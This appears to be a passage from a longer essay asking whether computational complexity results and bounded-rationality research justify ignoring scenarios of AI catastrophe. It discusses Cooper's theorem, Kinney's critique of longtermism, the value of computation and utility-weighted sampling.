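The conjecture that P ≠ NP is still open, although mathematicians and AI systems have recently made progress on an algebraic version of it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of that version, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described as a "warmup" for the main problem. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, as saying he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. The post on Computational Complexity advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. A proof of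 P ≠ NP would confirm what most experts already assume about the limits of reasoning. Even a proof that P = NP might not help limited reasoners much, because a polynomial-time method can still be too slow to use.

### The theorems about belief networks

Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a proposition in a belief network has a probability above zero. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a belief network can represent satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values to variables meets a list of conditions.

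Suppose a host is choosing among three guests. Either Ann or Bob must come, Ann will come only if Carol does, and Bob and Carol refuse to meet. Now imagine a network in which a separate fair coin decides whether each guest comes, and the proposition "the guest list works" is true exactly when all three conditions hold. Two of the eight possible lists work (Ann with Carol, and Bob alone), so the probability that the proposition is true is 25%.

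With 100 guests and hundreds of conditions, there are about 10³⁰ possible guest lists. The proposition still has a probability above zero exactly when at least one list meets every condition. A fast method for telling whether a probability is above zero would therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

Assuming that P ≠ NP, Cooper's theorem rules out a fast method that gives exact answers on every network. Some networks are still easy, as the chain of 30 propositions shows. The theorem also leaves open whether a fast method could get close to the right answer.

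Dagum and Luby (1993) showed in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that no fast method can approximate a probability given some evidence in every network either. This holds even for very rough approximations. According to *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, it is NP-hard to guarantee an error of less than 0.5. Always answering "50%" guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so no fast method can guarantee better than that on every network. Methods that use random numbers cannot do so reliably either, unless another widely held conjecture is false.

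The words "given some evidence" matter because without evidence, a computer can estimate a probability by simulation. In each run, it goes through the network in order, using random numbers to decide whether each proposition is true. The estimate is the fraction of runs in which the proposition of interest came out true. With about 2,000 runs, the estimate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being off by more than 5 percentage points, however complicated the network is.

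To take account of evidence in the same way, the computer has to throw out every run that doesn't match it. Suppose only one guest list in 10³⁰ works, and someone asks how likely Ann is to come given that the list works. The computer will almost certainly throw out every run it ever makes.

The guest list is hard partly because its rules are absolute, so the list is certain to work if the conditions hold and certain to fail otherwise. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) presents a fast method for networks without such extreme probabilities. Huggins explains that each proposition's probability varies with the propositions it depends on, and that the method is fast as long as the ratio of the highest probability to the lowest isn't too large. If a war would raise the chance of a chip shortage from 10% to 60%, the ratio is only 6. Many of the dependencies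 in scenarios of AI catastrophe are similarly soft, but some are absolute. For example, a machine must be built before anyone can lose control of it.

The time needed for an exact answer also depends on the diagram's shape. If the diagram is a tree, with no branches that rejoin, the time grows only in proportion to the number of propositions. Otherwise it depends on the network's "treewidth", which roughly measures how far the network is from being a tree. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) showed that low treewidth is the only feature of a diagram's shape that guarantees fast exact answers, assuming a conjecture about graphs and a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) adds that methods based on treewidth work efficiently on only a limited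 range of randomly generated networks.

Despite his own theorem, Cooper worked with Chavez on approximate inference. Their paper, *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, describes a method that quickly gives good approximations in many circumstances, for use in systems that reason about uncertain matters such as medical diagnoses.

### Kinney's argument

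The philosopher David Kinney used Cooper's theorem to argue that longtermism may be unable to guide action. His argument, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, has four premises.

- **Prevent Possible Harms.** If an event might happen and would be bad enough, people ought to take costly steps now to make it less likely or less harmful.
- **Don't Prevent Impossible Harms.** If an event will not happen, people should not take costly steps against it, however bad it would be. Kinney's example is Venus leaving its orbit tomorrow and hitting the Earth.
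- **No Efficient Algorithm.** There may be no fast method that takes any theory of how events are related, and any very harmful event, and correctly answers whether the event could occur. This is Cooper's theorem, if a "theory" is a belief network and an event that "could occur" is one with a probability above zero.
- **Independence of Bad Outcomes.** Nobody can tell which propositions would be terrible if true just from the shape of a network and its probabilities. Kinney added this premise to the mathematical version of the argument so that nobody could escape Cooper's theorem by considering only the harmful propositions.

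He also assumed that a rule can guide action in general only if people can efficiently find out what it recommends in any case. The first two premises require people to act against possible harms and ignore impossible ones. He concluded that longtermists may be unable to follow their own rule if no fast method can tell these harms apart.

Kinney wrote "may" because nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. He admitted that his evidence for P ≠ NP was expert opinion, which he was telling longtermists to distrust.

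The second premise is about events that will not happen in the ordinary-language version of the argument, but about events with a probability of zero in the mathematical version. Taken literally, the ordinary version implies that people shouldn't insure a house that will never burn down, even though they can't know that it won't. The mathematical version is much more plausible, but it applies only to harms that a person has completely ruled out.

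### Does anyone need a general method?

Longtermists need to judge only a few events, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe, rather than every event under every theory. Kinney raised this objection himself, and answered that an event's severity is no reason to think it sits in an easy part of the network. That is true, but it doesn't show that the event sits in a hard part either. His theorem holds if even one network is hard, so it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs about AI form a hard network.

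A commenter went further, arguing that forecasters who arrive at a number must have used a model they could calculate with. The difficulty of calculating with other models is then irrelevant, and the question is whether the simple models predict well. Kinney replied that when someone calls an event possible, that judgement may contradict their other beliefs without their noticing. He is right that nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, but this is as much a problem for a sceptic who gives AI catastrophe a probability of zero as for someone who gives it 5%.

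Kinney granted that anyone can draw a simple network that includes an AI catastrophe, but he doubted that such a network could justify a costly bet, because intelligence and the interactions between intelligent creatures are so complicated. He accepted the models behind warnings of catastrophic climate change because data support them. The climate is also extremely complicated, so the difference he sees between the two cases must come from the data rather than from Cooper's theorem. His best objection to forecasts of AI catastrophe is therefore that the evidence for them is weak, and that objection would be just as strong if P = NP.

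*Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) notes that it is NP-hard to work out from data which propositions in a network depend on which. So even with plenty of data, nobody can be sure in general of having found the best network. But climate scientists face the same limit and still build useful models.

### Is a rough answer good enough?

If there is a limit to how bad an event can be, and a minimum cost to doing anything about it, then people can ignore events below a certain probability. They need to know only whether a probability is above that cutoff, not whether it is exactly zero. Kinney replied that determining this is still NP-hard, relying on a theorem from *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994). However, simulation has difficulty when the probability is very close to the cutoff. If the cutoff is 1% and a simulation gives 5%, give or take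 half a point, the estimate is precise enough to decide. When someone cannot tell which side of the cutoff a probability is on, acting and not acting will often have nearly the same expected value, so choosing wrongly loses little expected value.

Kinney also pointed out that precise estimates take a lot of computation. Halving a simulation's margin of error takes four times as many runs. If an estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points takes a minute, one accurate to within a hundredth of a point takes about 174 days. This matters for very improbable disasters, where the margin of error has to be tiny.

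Checking whether a probability is as high as one in a million takes less computation than this suggests. Ten million runs are enough, because an event with a one-in-a-million chance has about a 0.005% chance of never occurring in that many runs. But no feasible number of runs could distinguish a probability of 10⁻³⁰ from zero. Cooper's theorem therefore matters most to someone who would act on probabilities that small, and the case for taking AI risk seriously usually involves much larger ones.

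Simulation works poorly when people want to revise their estimates in light of new evidence. Kinney noted that Dagum and Luby's faster method for doing this requires every combination of events to have a nonzero probability. He thought that longtermists who make that assumption must also limit how bad events can be, since otherwise they would have to spend heavily to prevent increasingly unlikely catastrophes.

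### Doubt about zero

Suppose that someone cannot work out whether their beliefs imply that an AI catastrophe is impossible. One commenter observed that such a person would be unlikely to give it a probability of zero. If the full calculation would give either 0% or 2%, with equal probability, the sensible figure to use for a decision today is 1%.

In mathematics, for example, any particular 20-digit number is either prime or not, so an ideal reasoner would give "this number is prime" a probability of 0 or 1. About 2% of 20-digit numbers are prime. Someone who has no time to test the number should bet as though the chance were 2%, rather than treat it as zero just because a test might show that the number isn't prime.

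Kinney objected that the 1% might contradict the person's other beliefs, which may imply that the true figure is zero. A commenter mentioned logical induction, a theory from Scott Garrabrant and colleagues of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before one has the resources to settle them. Kinney admired it but thought it too permissive. As he understood it, an inconsistency is harmless if no opponent could exploit it in polynomial time, so the theory would allow a probability of zero as readily as a positive one.

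That would show only that the theory gives no guidance here, which is no reason to choose zero. Zero also has a particular drawback. As the commenter noted, someone who assigns an event zero probability should accept a bet against it at any odds, and will have made a terrible bet if they later change their mind.

Kinney then said he feared a flood of conceivable disasters, each with some positive probability and requiring resources. The commenter suggested that this was his real objection and had more to do with Pascal's mugging than with computation. Kinney answered that the computational problem makes the mugging worse. But the worry about tiny probabilities would remain even if everyone could calculate them perfectly.

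In another exchange, a commenter compared AI risk to an election. Nobody can list every way a candidate might win, but it would be absurd to give the candidate no chance, and the commenter argued that the same is true of "AI causes human extinction by 2100". Kinney responded that even a broad class of events can have a probability of zero. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, there are infinitely many sequences in which only finitely many tosses land heads, but the probability of getting one of these sequences is zero. The example is correct, but we can prove the result because we understand exactly how the coin works, and nobody has a comparable proof that AI catastrophe has a probability of zero.

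### The drowning child

Kinney recommended that effective altruists return to helping people who are in danger now. He cited the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by should obviously save even if it ruins their new clothes. Kinney said that this judgement does not depend on our ability to predict.

But saving the child also has effects that spread through the future, and a commenter asked why it isn't NP-hard to decide whether those effects are good overall. The commenter also pointed out that the difficulty affects moral theories unrelated to longtermism, such as one that forbids any action with a chance above zero of killing someone. Very few rules could guide action if people had to be able to work out efficiently what a rule requires in every possible case.

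In a more moderate answer to another reader, Kinney said we should be sceptical when people call an event possible if it has never happened and nobody has a well-developed model of what would produce it. He added that longer-term predictions have these features more often. This sensibly distinguishes the pond from an AI catastrophe, but the distinction again depends on evidence, whereas Cooper's theorem applies equally to both.

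Kinney also agreed with a reader who suggested making society more resilient instead of predicting specific disasters. Stores of food and backup power, for example, would be useful in a war, a pandemic or an AI attack on the electricity grid. A limited reasoner can see the value of such measures without knowing how likely each disaster is, as long as it is clear that one of them might well happen. Resilience would help less against an AI that permanently takes control.

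### Reasoners with unlimited time

If these problems came only from a lack of computing power, an ideal reasoner might at least show us what to aim for. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known ideal, Solomonoff induction, in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions of what will come next. If any computable process generates the observations, the method soon predicts almost as well as someone who knew the process from the start (Leike 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*).

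Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, meaning no computer can carry it out exactly, however long it runs. The exact weights depend on what every program would eventually produce, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Being uncomputable is much worse than being NP-hard, because a computer can solve a typical NP-hard problem given enough time.

Even a being that could do Solomonoff induction would have trouble using it to make decisions. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that puts a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. The agent gives some probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen, and a computer could calculate a positive lower bound for each rule's probability. The agent's utility function assigns a value to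 each number it might get back. De Blanc proved that if this function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined.

The proof relies on how quickly the output of computer programs can grow. Consider the largest number that any of the first n programs in a list of all programs produces. As n increases, this number repeatedly exceeds every function that a computer could calculate. The agent's probabilities cannot shrink that fast, because they stay above a lower bound that a computer could calculate. So for infinitely many hypotheses, the probability multiplied by the size of the payoff is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms never settles on a value.

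An option may have no expected value when there are infinitely many hypotheses about its payoff. Suppose the first hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 and a payoff of 2, the next a probability of 1/4 and a payoff of −4, the next a probability of 1/8 and a payoff of 8, and so on. Multiplying each probability by its payoff gives 1, −1, 1, −1, .... The running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so it never settles on an expected value, however many hypotheses the agent adds.

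*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that interact with the world repeatedly. De Blanc questioned its assumption that the agent cares only about what it perceives, which is like caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. Either dropping this assumption or considering fewer hypotheses might avoid the problem. He thought the simplest remedy might be a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be, so that expected utility is always defined.

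A well-defined utility function doesn't guarantee that there is a best choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an agent that ought to take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. No time to act is best, and if the agent waits forever, it never takes the action it ought to take.

Kruel felt that something goes wrong when people multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes. De Blanc's theorem raises a wider problem, because under its assumptions the expected utility of every untried option is undefined, including that of a donation to a malaria charity. This is a reason to change the utility function, the set of hypotheses or the decision rule, but not to leave out only the hypotheses about AI.

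The hardness results likewise support Kruel's third premise, since a limited reasoner has no general way to calculate exact expected values, but not his fourth, that such a reasoner does better to discount scenarios of AI catastrophe. Someone who wants to ignore a scenario because its probability is zero, or below some cutoff, has to answer the same NP-hard question as someone who wants to act on it. A sceptic who dismisses the scenario without doing the calculation is relying on a rough judgement, as are the people who fear it.

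## Choosing what to think about with limited time

A reasoner who cannot calculate everything has to choose which questions to work on and when to stop. Kruel's fourth premise, that a limited reasoner does better to discount scenarios of AI catastrophe, is advice about that choice. To judge it, we have to compare the time and effort of thinking more about such a scenario with what we might gain.

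### Thinking has a cost

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational person of economic theory as someone who has complete information about his options, foresees their consequences and can work out which is best. The economist Herbert Simon objected that real people and firms have little time and limited ability to reason. He proposed studying "bounded rationality", or how they choose within those limits. Much of his work concerned "satisficing", which means searching until you find an option that meets a standard you set beforehand. For example, someone selling a house might take the first offer above £300,000 without waiting to learn what other buyers would pay.

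The psychologist Tom Griffiths writes in *Humans* that Simon deliberately left the term "bounded rationality" vague so that people would think about alternatives to the classical theory. The statistician I. J. Good was more exact. In 1971 he distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility as though thinking took no time or effort, from "type II" rationality, which also takes that time and effort into account. The difference can be enormous. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, mentions a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

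On Good's view, someone can reasonably stop thinking about a scenario that might well be true if the time would be better spent elsewhere. People also don't have to calculate expected utilities to maximise them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that expected utility theory specifies which acts are best, but not how people should find them. People may find them with less time and effort by following habits and simple rules than by calculating. "Ignore strange stories about the future" could be such a rule, if people lose little when it fails.

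### The value of computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a formula in 1991. It gives the value of a computation, which can be any step of thinking, such as running a simulation or checking a premise. For someone who will take only one more step before deciding, the formula is:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after the step − expected value of the best action now − cost of the step

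The expected value after the step is an average over all the results the step might give. If none of those results would change the decision, the step has no benefit and only uses up time, so its value is negative. When no further thinking has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison to AI agents that operate computer programs, to decide how much they should think, gather evidence and check their work.

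Suppose a safety measure costs 50 and has a 2% chance of being needed, in which case it gains 1,000. Adopting it is worth 0.02 × 1,000 − 50 = −30 on average, so doing nothing is better. Now suppose a study costing 5 would show for certain whether the measure is needed. In 98% of cases the measure isn't needed, and the reasoner loses only the 5 spent on the study. In the other 2%, the reasoner adopts the measure and gains 1,000 − 50 = 950, before subtracting the cost of the study. The study is therefore worth 0.02 × 950 − 5 = 14 on average.

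A scenario can thus be too improbable to act on but still worth thinking about. The table shows how the best choice changes with the scenario's probability.

| Chance that the measure is needed | Ignore | Act now | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | −49 | −4 |
| 2% | 0 | −30 | 14 |
| 50% | 0 | 450 | 470 |
| 95% | 0 | 900 | 897.5 |

With these figures, study is the best choice whenever the probability is between about 0.5% and 90%. Without a study, someone who put the danger at 1% would do nothing and someone who put it at 20% would act at once, but both should choose the study if it is available. The range is so wide because the study in the example is cheap and conclusive, which research on AI catastrophe usually isn't.

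Suppose instead that the only kind of study available costs 2 and gives the right answer 70% of the time. A positive result raises the probability from 2% to 4.5%, still below the 5% at which the measure is worth adopting. One study therefore can't change the decision, and the one-step formula values it at −2. But a second, independent positive result would raise the probability to 10%, and adopting the measure would then gain 50 on average. Someone who runs the second study only if the first is positive can expect to gain about 2.3 overall.

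Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, illustrate the same trap with an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, but two or more could be, so a manager who judges each simulation as if it were the last will run too few. Russell and Wefald's full definition avoids this by taking into account the steps that may follow and the time they take. In one test, a computer could gather more evidence, at a penalty, before predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A method that looked more than one step ahead did 20% better on average than the one-step rule. A sceptic who judges each new paper on AI risk by whether it alone would change his mind could make the manager's mistake.

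Working out the best sequence of steps takes time and, as Russell and Subramanian note, is often harder than the original problem. Callaway and colleagues knew of no general method that was both accurate and practical for large problems. Simple rules for choosing what to think about can still help. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that programs using such rules have outperformed programs that don't reason about the choice at all.

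### Dmytry, Kruel and Wei Dai

In 2012 a LessWrong writer called Dmytry raised a possibility that the example leaves out, that nobody could finish the study in time. His post *A belief propagation graph* diagrams how people come to believe things about AI risk. Biases, including those picked up from fiction, affect a belief almost at once. A valid estimate has to pass through many hard questions with unknown answers, and Dmytry thought that producing one would take nearly as long as building the AI. Anyone who offers an estimate sooner has therefore got it mainly from the faster routes. He compared the problem to mathematics homework in which the answer only starts to improve after a lot of work.

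Dmytry concluded that a crude approximation to an ideal method can be worse than a simple rule. His example was predicting the income from a new software project in much less time than the project would take. A rigorous calculation is impossible, so he would look at how similar projects had done and enter a couple of programming contests to see whether he was capable of the work. He called jumping straight to an approximation of the most rigorous method "cargo cult not rationality", meaning that it imitates good reasoning without the parts that make it work.

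Dmytry was right that approximations can be very bad. Treating six related steps as independent, as in the earlier example, gave a 1.2% chance of catastrophe when the correct answer was 16%. But his simple rule needs a set of similar cases, and people disagree about what AI resembles. Some might compare it to earlier technologies, hardly any of which have threatened humanity's survival, and others to the arrival of humans, which was a disaster for many other species. Dmytry also accepted that fiction can bias people in either direction, so the criticism in his diagram applies equally to those who feel sure that AI is safe.

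The numbers above can illustrate his point about delay. Suppose the study would settle the question but has only a one in four chance of doing so in time. At a 2% risk, its value falls to 0.25 × 19 − 5, or −0.25, and the best choice is to ignore the danger. At a 10% risk, acting at once would gain 50 on average and waiting for the study only about 19. A lack of time to think can therefore be a reason to ignore the danger or to act at once, depending on a rough probability that the reasoner has to supply anyway.

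Wei Dai said that, apart from fiction, none of the biases Dmytry listed seemed to apply to him, and he invited people to name any he had overlooked. Kruel suggested biases that come from methods designed for reasoners with unlimited resources. When Wei Dai asked for specifics, Kruel gave three: taking ideas too seriously, using approximations of intractable methods to judge matters such as AI risk, and believing in unseen things that a theory implies without discounting them enough.

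Wei Dai replied that he would use the right methods for limited reasoners if he knew them, and that he had tried to find them. He added that any such method would surely also take some ideas very seriously. He had written earlier that without good formal tools it is hard to do much better than small improvements on gut instinct, which does not fit the overconfidence Kruel described. As evidence, Kruel cited a comment in which Wei Dai seemed to blame an AI researcher for the stock market crash of 2000. The comment was a joke, and Kruel conceded that his impression of Wei Dai had probably been wrong.

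Kruel's general warning holds despite this bad example, but Wei Dai had the stronger argument, since Kruel offered no better method. Computer scientists had at least defined what to look for. In the 1990s, Russell and Subramanian proposed "bounded optimality," in which a reasoner runs the program that does best on its particular machine in the environments it will face. Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence* that the program has to account for the limited computation a machine can do before the world changes. He and Subramanian could construct such programs for simple cases such as an automated mail-sorting facility, but that falls far short of a method for judging AI risk.

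The definition is still useful because it applies to policies instead of single decisions. We should judge a rule for handling strange ideas by its results across all the strange ideas someone will meet. Suppose one alarming idea in 1,000 is true, missing it would lose 1,000,000 units of value, and a first look at each idea uses up 100 units and reliably identifies the true one. Looking at all 1,000 ideas would use up 100,000 units and save 1,000,000. A policy of never looking would be right 999 times out of 1,000 but would still be a bad policy. So Wei Dai was probably right that a good method would take some strange ideas seriously, though this doesn't establish whether AI catastrophe should be one of them.

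### Looking at extreme outcomes more often

Someone who examines a scenario has to choose which of its possible outcomes to imagine. If they have time for only ten, and pick them at random in proportion to their probability, they will miss a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

Suppose an action has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so its expected value is about −9. If people judge it by imagining ten outcomes, each drawn according to its probability, about nine in ten of them will imagine only gains and estimate its value at +1. Most of the others will imagine the disaster once and estimate about −99. These estimates are correct on average, but hardly any are close to −9, and nine people in ten accept a terrible gamble. According to Griffiths, the variability of small samples is a bigger problem than their bias.

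In *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (2018), the psychologists Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu worked out a better way to choose a small sample. They call it utility-weighted sampling. The reasoner imagines each outcome with a frequency proportional to:

probability of the outcome × distance between its value and the action's expected value

The reasoner doesn't yet know the expected value, so they have to use a stand-in, such as zero or the average result of similar decisions. They imagine extreme outcomes too often, and then correct for this by dividing each outcome's weight in the final average by its distance from the stand-in.

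With zero as the stand-in, the disaster in the example gets 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the gain gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. About 91% of the outcomes the reasoner imagines are therefore disasters, and a typical sample of ten has nine disasters and one gain. Weighting each disaster by 1/1,000 and the gain by 1 gives an average of about −8, close to the true −9. A reasoner using this method will refuse the gamble more than 99.9% of the time.

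Lieder and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette. Someone who imagines outcomes at their true frequencies must imagine 51 of them to be 99.99% sure of declining to play, while someone who uses utility-weighted sampling needs only one. If the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, the first person must imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of including it. This is the strongest argument that a limited reasoner should pay more attention to improbable catastrophes than their probability alone suggests.

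### Do people think this way?

Lieder and colleagues also used their method to explain some well-known human errors. They asked 100 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015 and to rate how extreme each event was. The more extreme an event was, the more people tended to overestimate it. They overestimated suicide by 927% and divorce by 27%, and they underestimated by about half how many people had moved home. But most of the extreme events were also rare, and people may simply overestimate rare events.

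An earlier experiment by Madan and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between doors that won or lost points. One door won either 40 points or nothing, with equal chances, and another lost either 40 points or nothing. Although the moderate and extreme outcomes were equally common, people overestimated how often the extreme ones occurred. The sampling method predicts this, and it also predicts that the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and overpriced insurance, because jackpots and disasters are both extreme and come to mind too often. In a contest to predict how people choose between gambles, the model's predictions matched their preferences 87% of the time and were nearly as accurate as those of the best existing models.

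This doesn't show that people's fears are well judged. Lieder and colleagues say their results need "a grain of salt", because nobody has measured how much effort the brain needs to imagine an outcome. If it needs very little, people could imagine many more outcomes before deciding, and their biases would be larger than their limits can justify. The model also fails to explain some errors that depend on probabilities alone.

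Other experiments found that people often neglect rare events instead. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that participants who learned the odds from experience acted as though rare events happened less often than they did. This effect was considerably larger than the extra weight they gave to extreme outcomes, though it was weaker when the rare event was also extreme. By contrast, Lieder and colleagues note that people tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when someone describes the odds to them. People know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, and have not seen one in their daily experience of AI. We might therefore expect them to worry too much if they rely on arguments and stories, and too little if they rely on their own experience.

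### When the correction fails

Utility-weighted sampling can produce good decisions along with bad beliefs. In the example of the 1% disaster, there is a 39% chance that all ten imagined outcomes are disasters. The reasoner then considers no gains, and the action seems to be worth −1,000 instead of −9. They will still rightly refuse the gamble, but if they used that figure to decide how much to spend on protection, they might spend 100 times too much. Lieder and colleagues accept this distortion in exchange for faster decisions. It could be a serious problem for AI risk, since governments and donors have to decide how much to spend as well as whether to worry.

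Many people also skip the correction. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, participants who could draw 10 or 20 numbers from a lopsided distribution drew too many of the rare ones, which biased the averages they saw, though larger samples reduced the error. *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* adds that even an efficient rule for when to stop gathering evidence will leave some people with extreme views, because the first thing they find is so striking that they stop looking. A reader who stops after one frightening story about AI, or one reassuring conversation with a chatbot, could form an extreme view in this way.

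The method also needs a probability for each outcome in advance. If someone believes that a disaster has a 1% chance when the true figure is 0.01%, even careful sampling will reproduce the mistake. After the talk in which Griffiths described the method, the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how someone who had never experienced a shark attack could sample one. Griffiths answered that people combine their memories with what others tell them and what they have read. For AI catastrophe, those sources include a good deal of science fiction, which was Dmytry's complaint. The method can help a limited reasoner avoid overlooking a disaster, but it can't provide evidence that the disaster is likely, and a badly chosen set of scenarios will still mislead the reasoner.

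### Neglect, study or precaution

How much someone should think about AI catastrophe depends partly on what they could do about it. Someone whose choices will hardly affect the outcome gains little from studying it, and can reasonably leave it alone even if they think the danger is large. For a government writing safety rules, a slightly better decision may be worth years of research. Many people can also use the same study. If 100 organisations face the decision in the first example and one answer would settle it for all of them, the study still costs 5, but its expected benefit rises from 19 to 1,900.

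Limits on time and computing power are thus a good reason for most people to leave research on AI risk to others, and for researchers to drop questions whose answers wouldn't change anyone's decision, but a poor reason for everyone to ignore the risk. Kruel could have accepted much of this, since he said he would give researchers on existential risk a share of the world's resources. He resisted letting the calculation justify drastic action, and the example supports him as long as the probability is low and the action is expensive.

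Precaution makes most sense when it does little harm and gives people time to learn more. Dmytry himself called a general aversion to irreversible actions "a very solid heuristic for any bounded agent" when arguing that a superhuman machine would have reason to spare humanity, since it could always destroy us later but could never undo having done so. The rule applies at least as well to people deciding whether to build the machine. Suppose that, in the case where the study had only a one in four chance of finishing in time, a delay would guarantee an answer before anyone had to decide. If the harm from the delay were 5, studying would be worth 9 instead of −0.25. If the harm were more than 14, ignoring the danger would be better. Someone who thinks slowing AI down would cause many deaths, for example by holding up medical research, could therefore accept this reasoning and still oppose a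 delay.

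## Errors that come from calculating only some outcomes

People who calculate the expected value of a donation or a law include only a few of its possible outcomes, because there are too many to list. The total therefore depends partly on how they came to think of those outcomes. In debates about AI risk, they often thought of them because somebody else pointed them out.

A LessWrong commenter illustrated the problem with an endless sum:

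1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

The infinite series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... adds up to about 0.69. Someone who stops after the first term gets 1. Someone who adds only the first four positive terms, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7, gets about 1.68, which is about three times as far off even though they used four times as many terms.

The same thing can happen when people add up the effects of an action. Suppose a policy has 1,000 effects of equal size, 300 good and 700 bad. An advocate who describes 20 of the good ones makes it look excellent without saying anything false. A random sample of 20 would contain more good effects than bad only about 2% of the time, but nobody knows how to draw a random sample of the consequences of funding AI research.

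A commenter on *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, a 2013 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argued that leaving out a valid argument can make an estimate more accurate if someone chose that argument because it suited them. Christiano agreed that people should correct for a bias they know about, but asked how anyone would know to throw out an argument without knowing that it was biased.

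It is better to ask how likely you would have been to hear the argument even if its conclusion were false than to throw it out. Yudkowsky gives the example of a "clever arguer" who wants to convince people that a box contains a diamond. He points out true signs, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. Suppose there are ten signs, and each has a 60% chance of being favourable if the box holds a diamond and a 40% chance if it is empty. If you check three signs at random and all are favourable, your estimate should rise from 50% to 77%. If the arguer has checked all ten and shows you three favourable ones, it should rise only to 54%, because he could have done the same with 83% of empty boxes. If he can find only two, it should fall to about 8%.

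### Privileging a hypothesis

Singling out one possibility can also make it seem important when many others are equally likely. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky imagines detectives investigating a murder in a city of a million people, with no fingerprints or witnesses. One detective suggests considering whether Mortimer Q. Snodgrass did it, since he might have. Yudkowsky calls this the fallacy of privileging the hypothesis. It would not be a fallacy if the detective already had a reason to single out Snodgrass, even an informant's hearsay that a court would not accept.

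Most of the work in solving such a case is finding the right suspect, a step that detectives skip if they start by discussing Snodgrass's alibi. To raise the probability of his guilt from one in a million to 10%, they need evidence that is about 110,000 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. To raise it from 10% to 90%, they need evidence that is only 81 times as likely.

A commenter on Christiano's post thought that people who worried about far-fetched scenarios were making this mistake. The probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios can't add up to more than 1. He suspected that if these people rated every equally far-fetched story the same way, the total would be enormous. Another commenter asked in what sense a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman AI, was one of a very large number of equally plausible hypotheses.

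Both have a point, because they are discussing claims of different breadth. A story in which a paperclip company's computer takes over the world with molecular machines has countless alternatives, and anyone who treats it as a forecast is favoring it over the others without enough evidence. "AI will improve very quickly once it reaches human level" has only a few alternatives, such as slow improvement or no improvement. Large companies are also trying to build machines that outperform people at almost everything, which is a reason to investigate AI in particular but doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

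### Who produces the arguments

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere worries that selection has distorted the whole debate. He thinks a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about the danger of AGI, and that no community has put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

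A member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared this with Christian theology. Many more people argue full-time for Christianity than against it, so even a fair-minded outsider may think believers have an answer to everything. Likewise, someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at less than one in a million will probably go and work on something else. People who study AI risk could probably rebut this sceptic's reasons, but the sceptic's case might be much stronger after years of work that hardly any sceptics will do.

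Sempere also describes how the imbalance can stay hidden. Some advocates say they can persuade each newcomer by answering that person's particular doubts. An advocate who has prepared for every common objection may therefore persuade each newcomer, even if the objections together would outweigh the case for AI risk.

Selection undermines the claim that one side must be right because its arguments look better to anyone who studies them, but it does not show that the side is wrong. The Samotsvety member noted that defenders of evolution had also built up a large stock of replies to creationists. Sempere puts the chance of doom at about 10% and still considers the risk important, but he objects to estimates of 70% or 80% and above.

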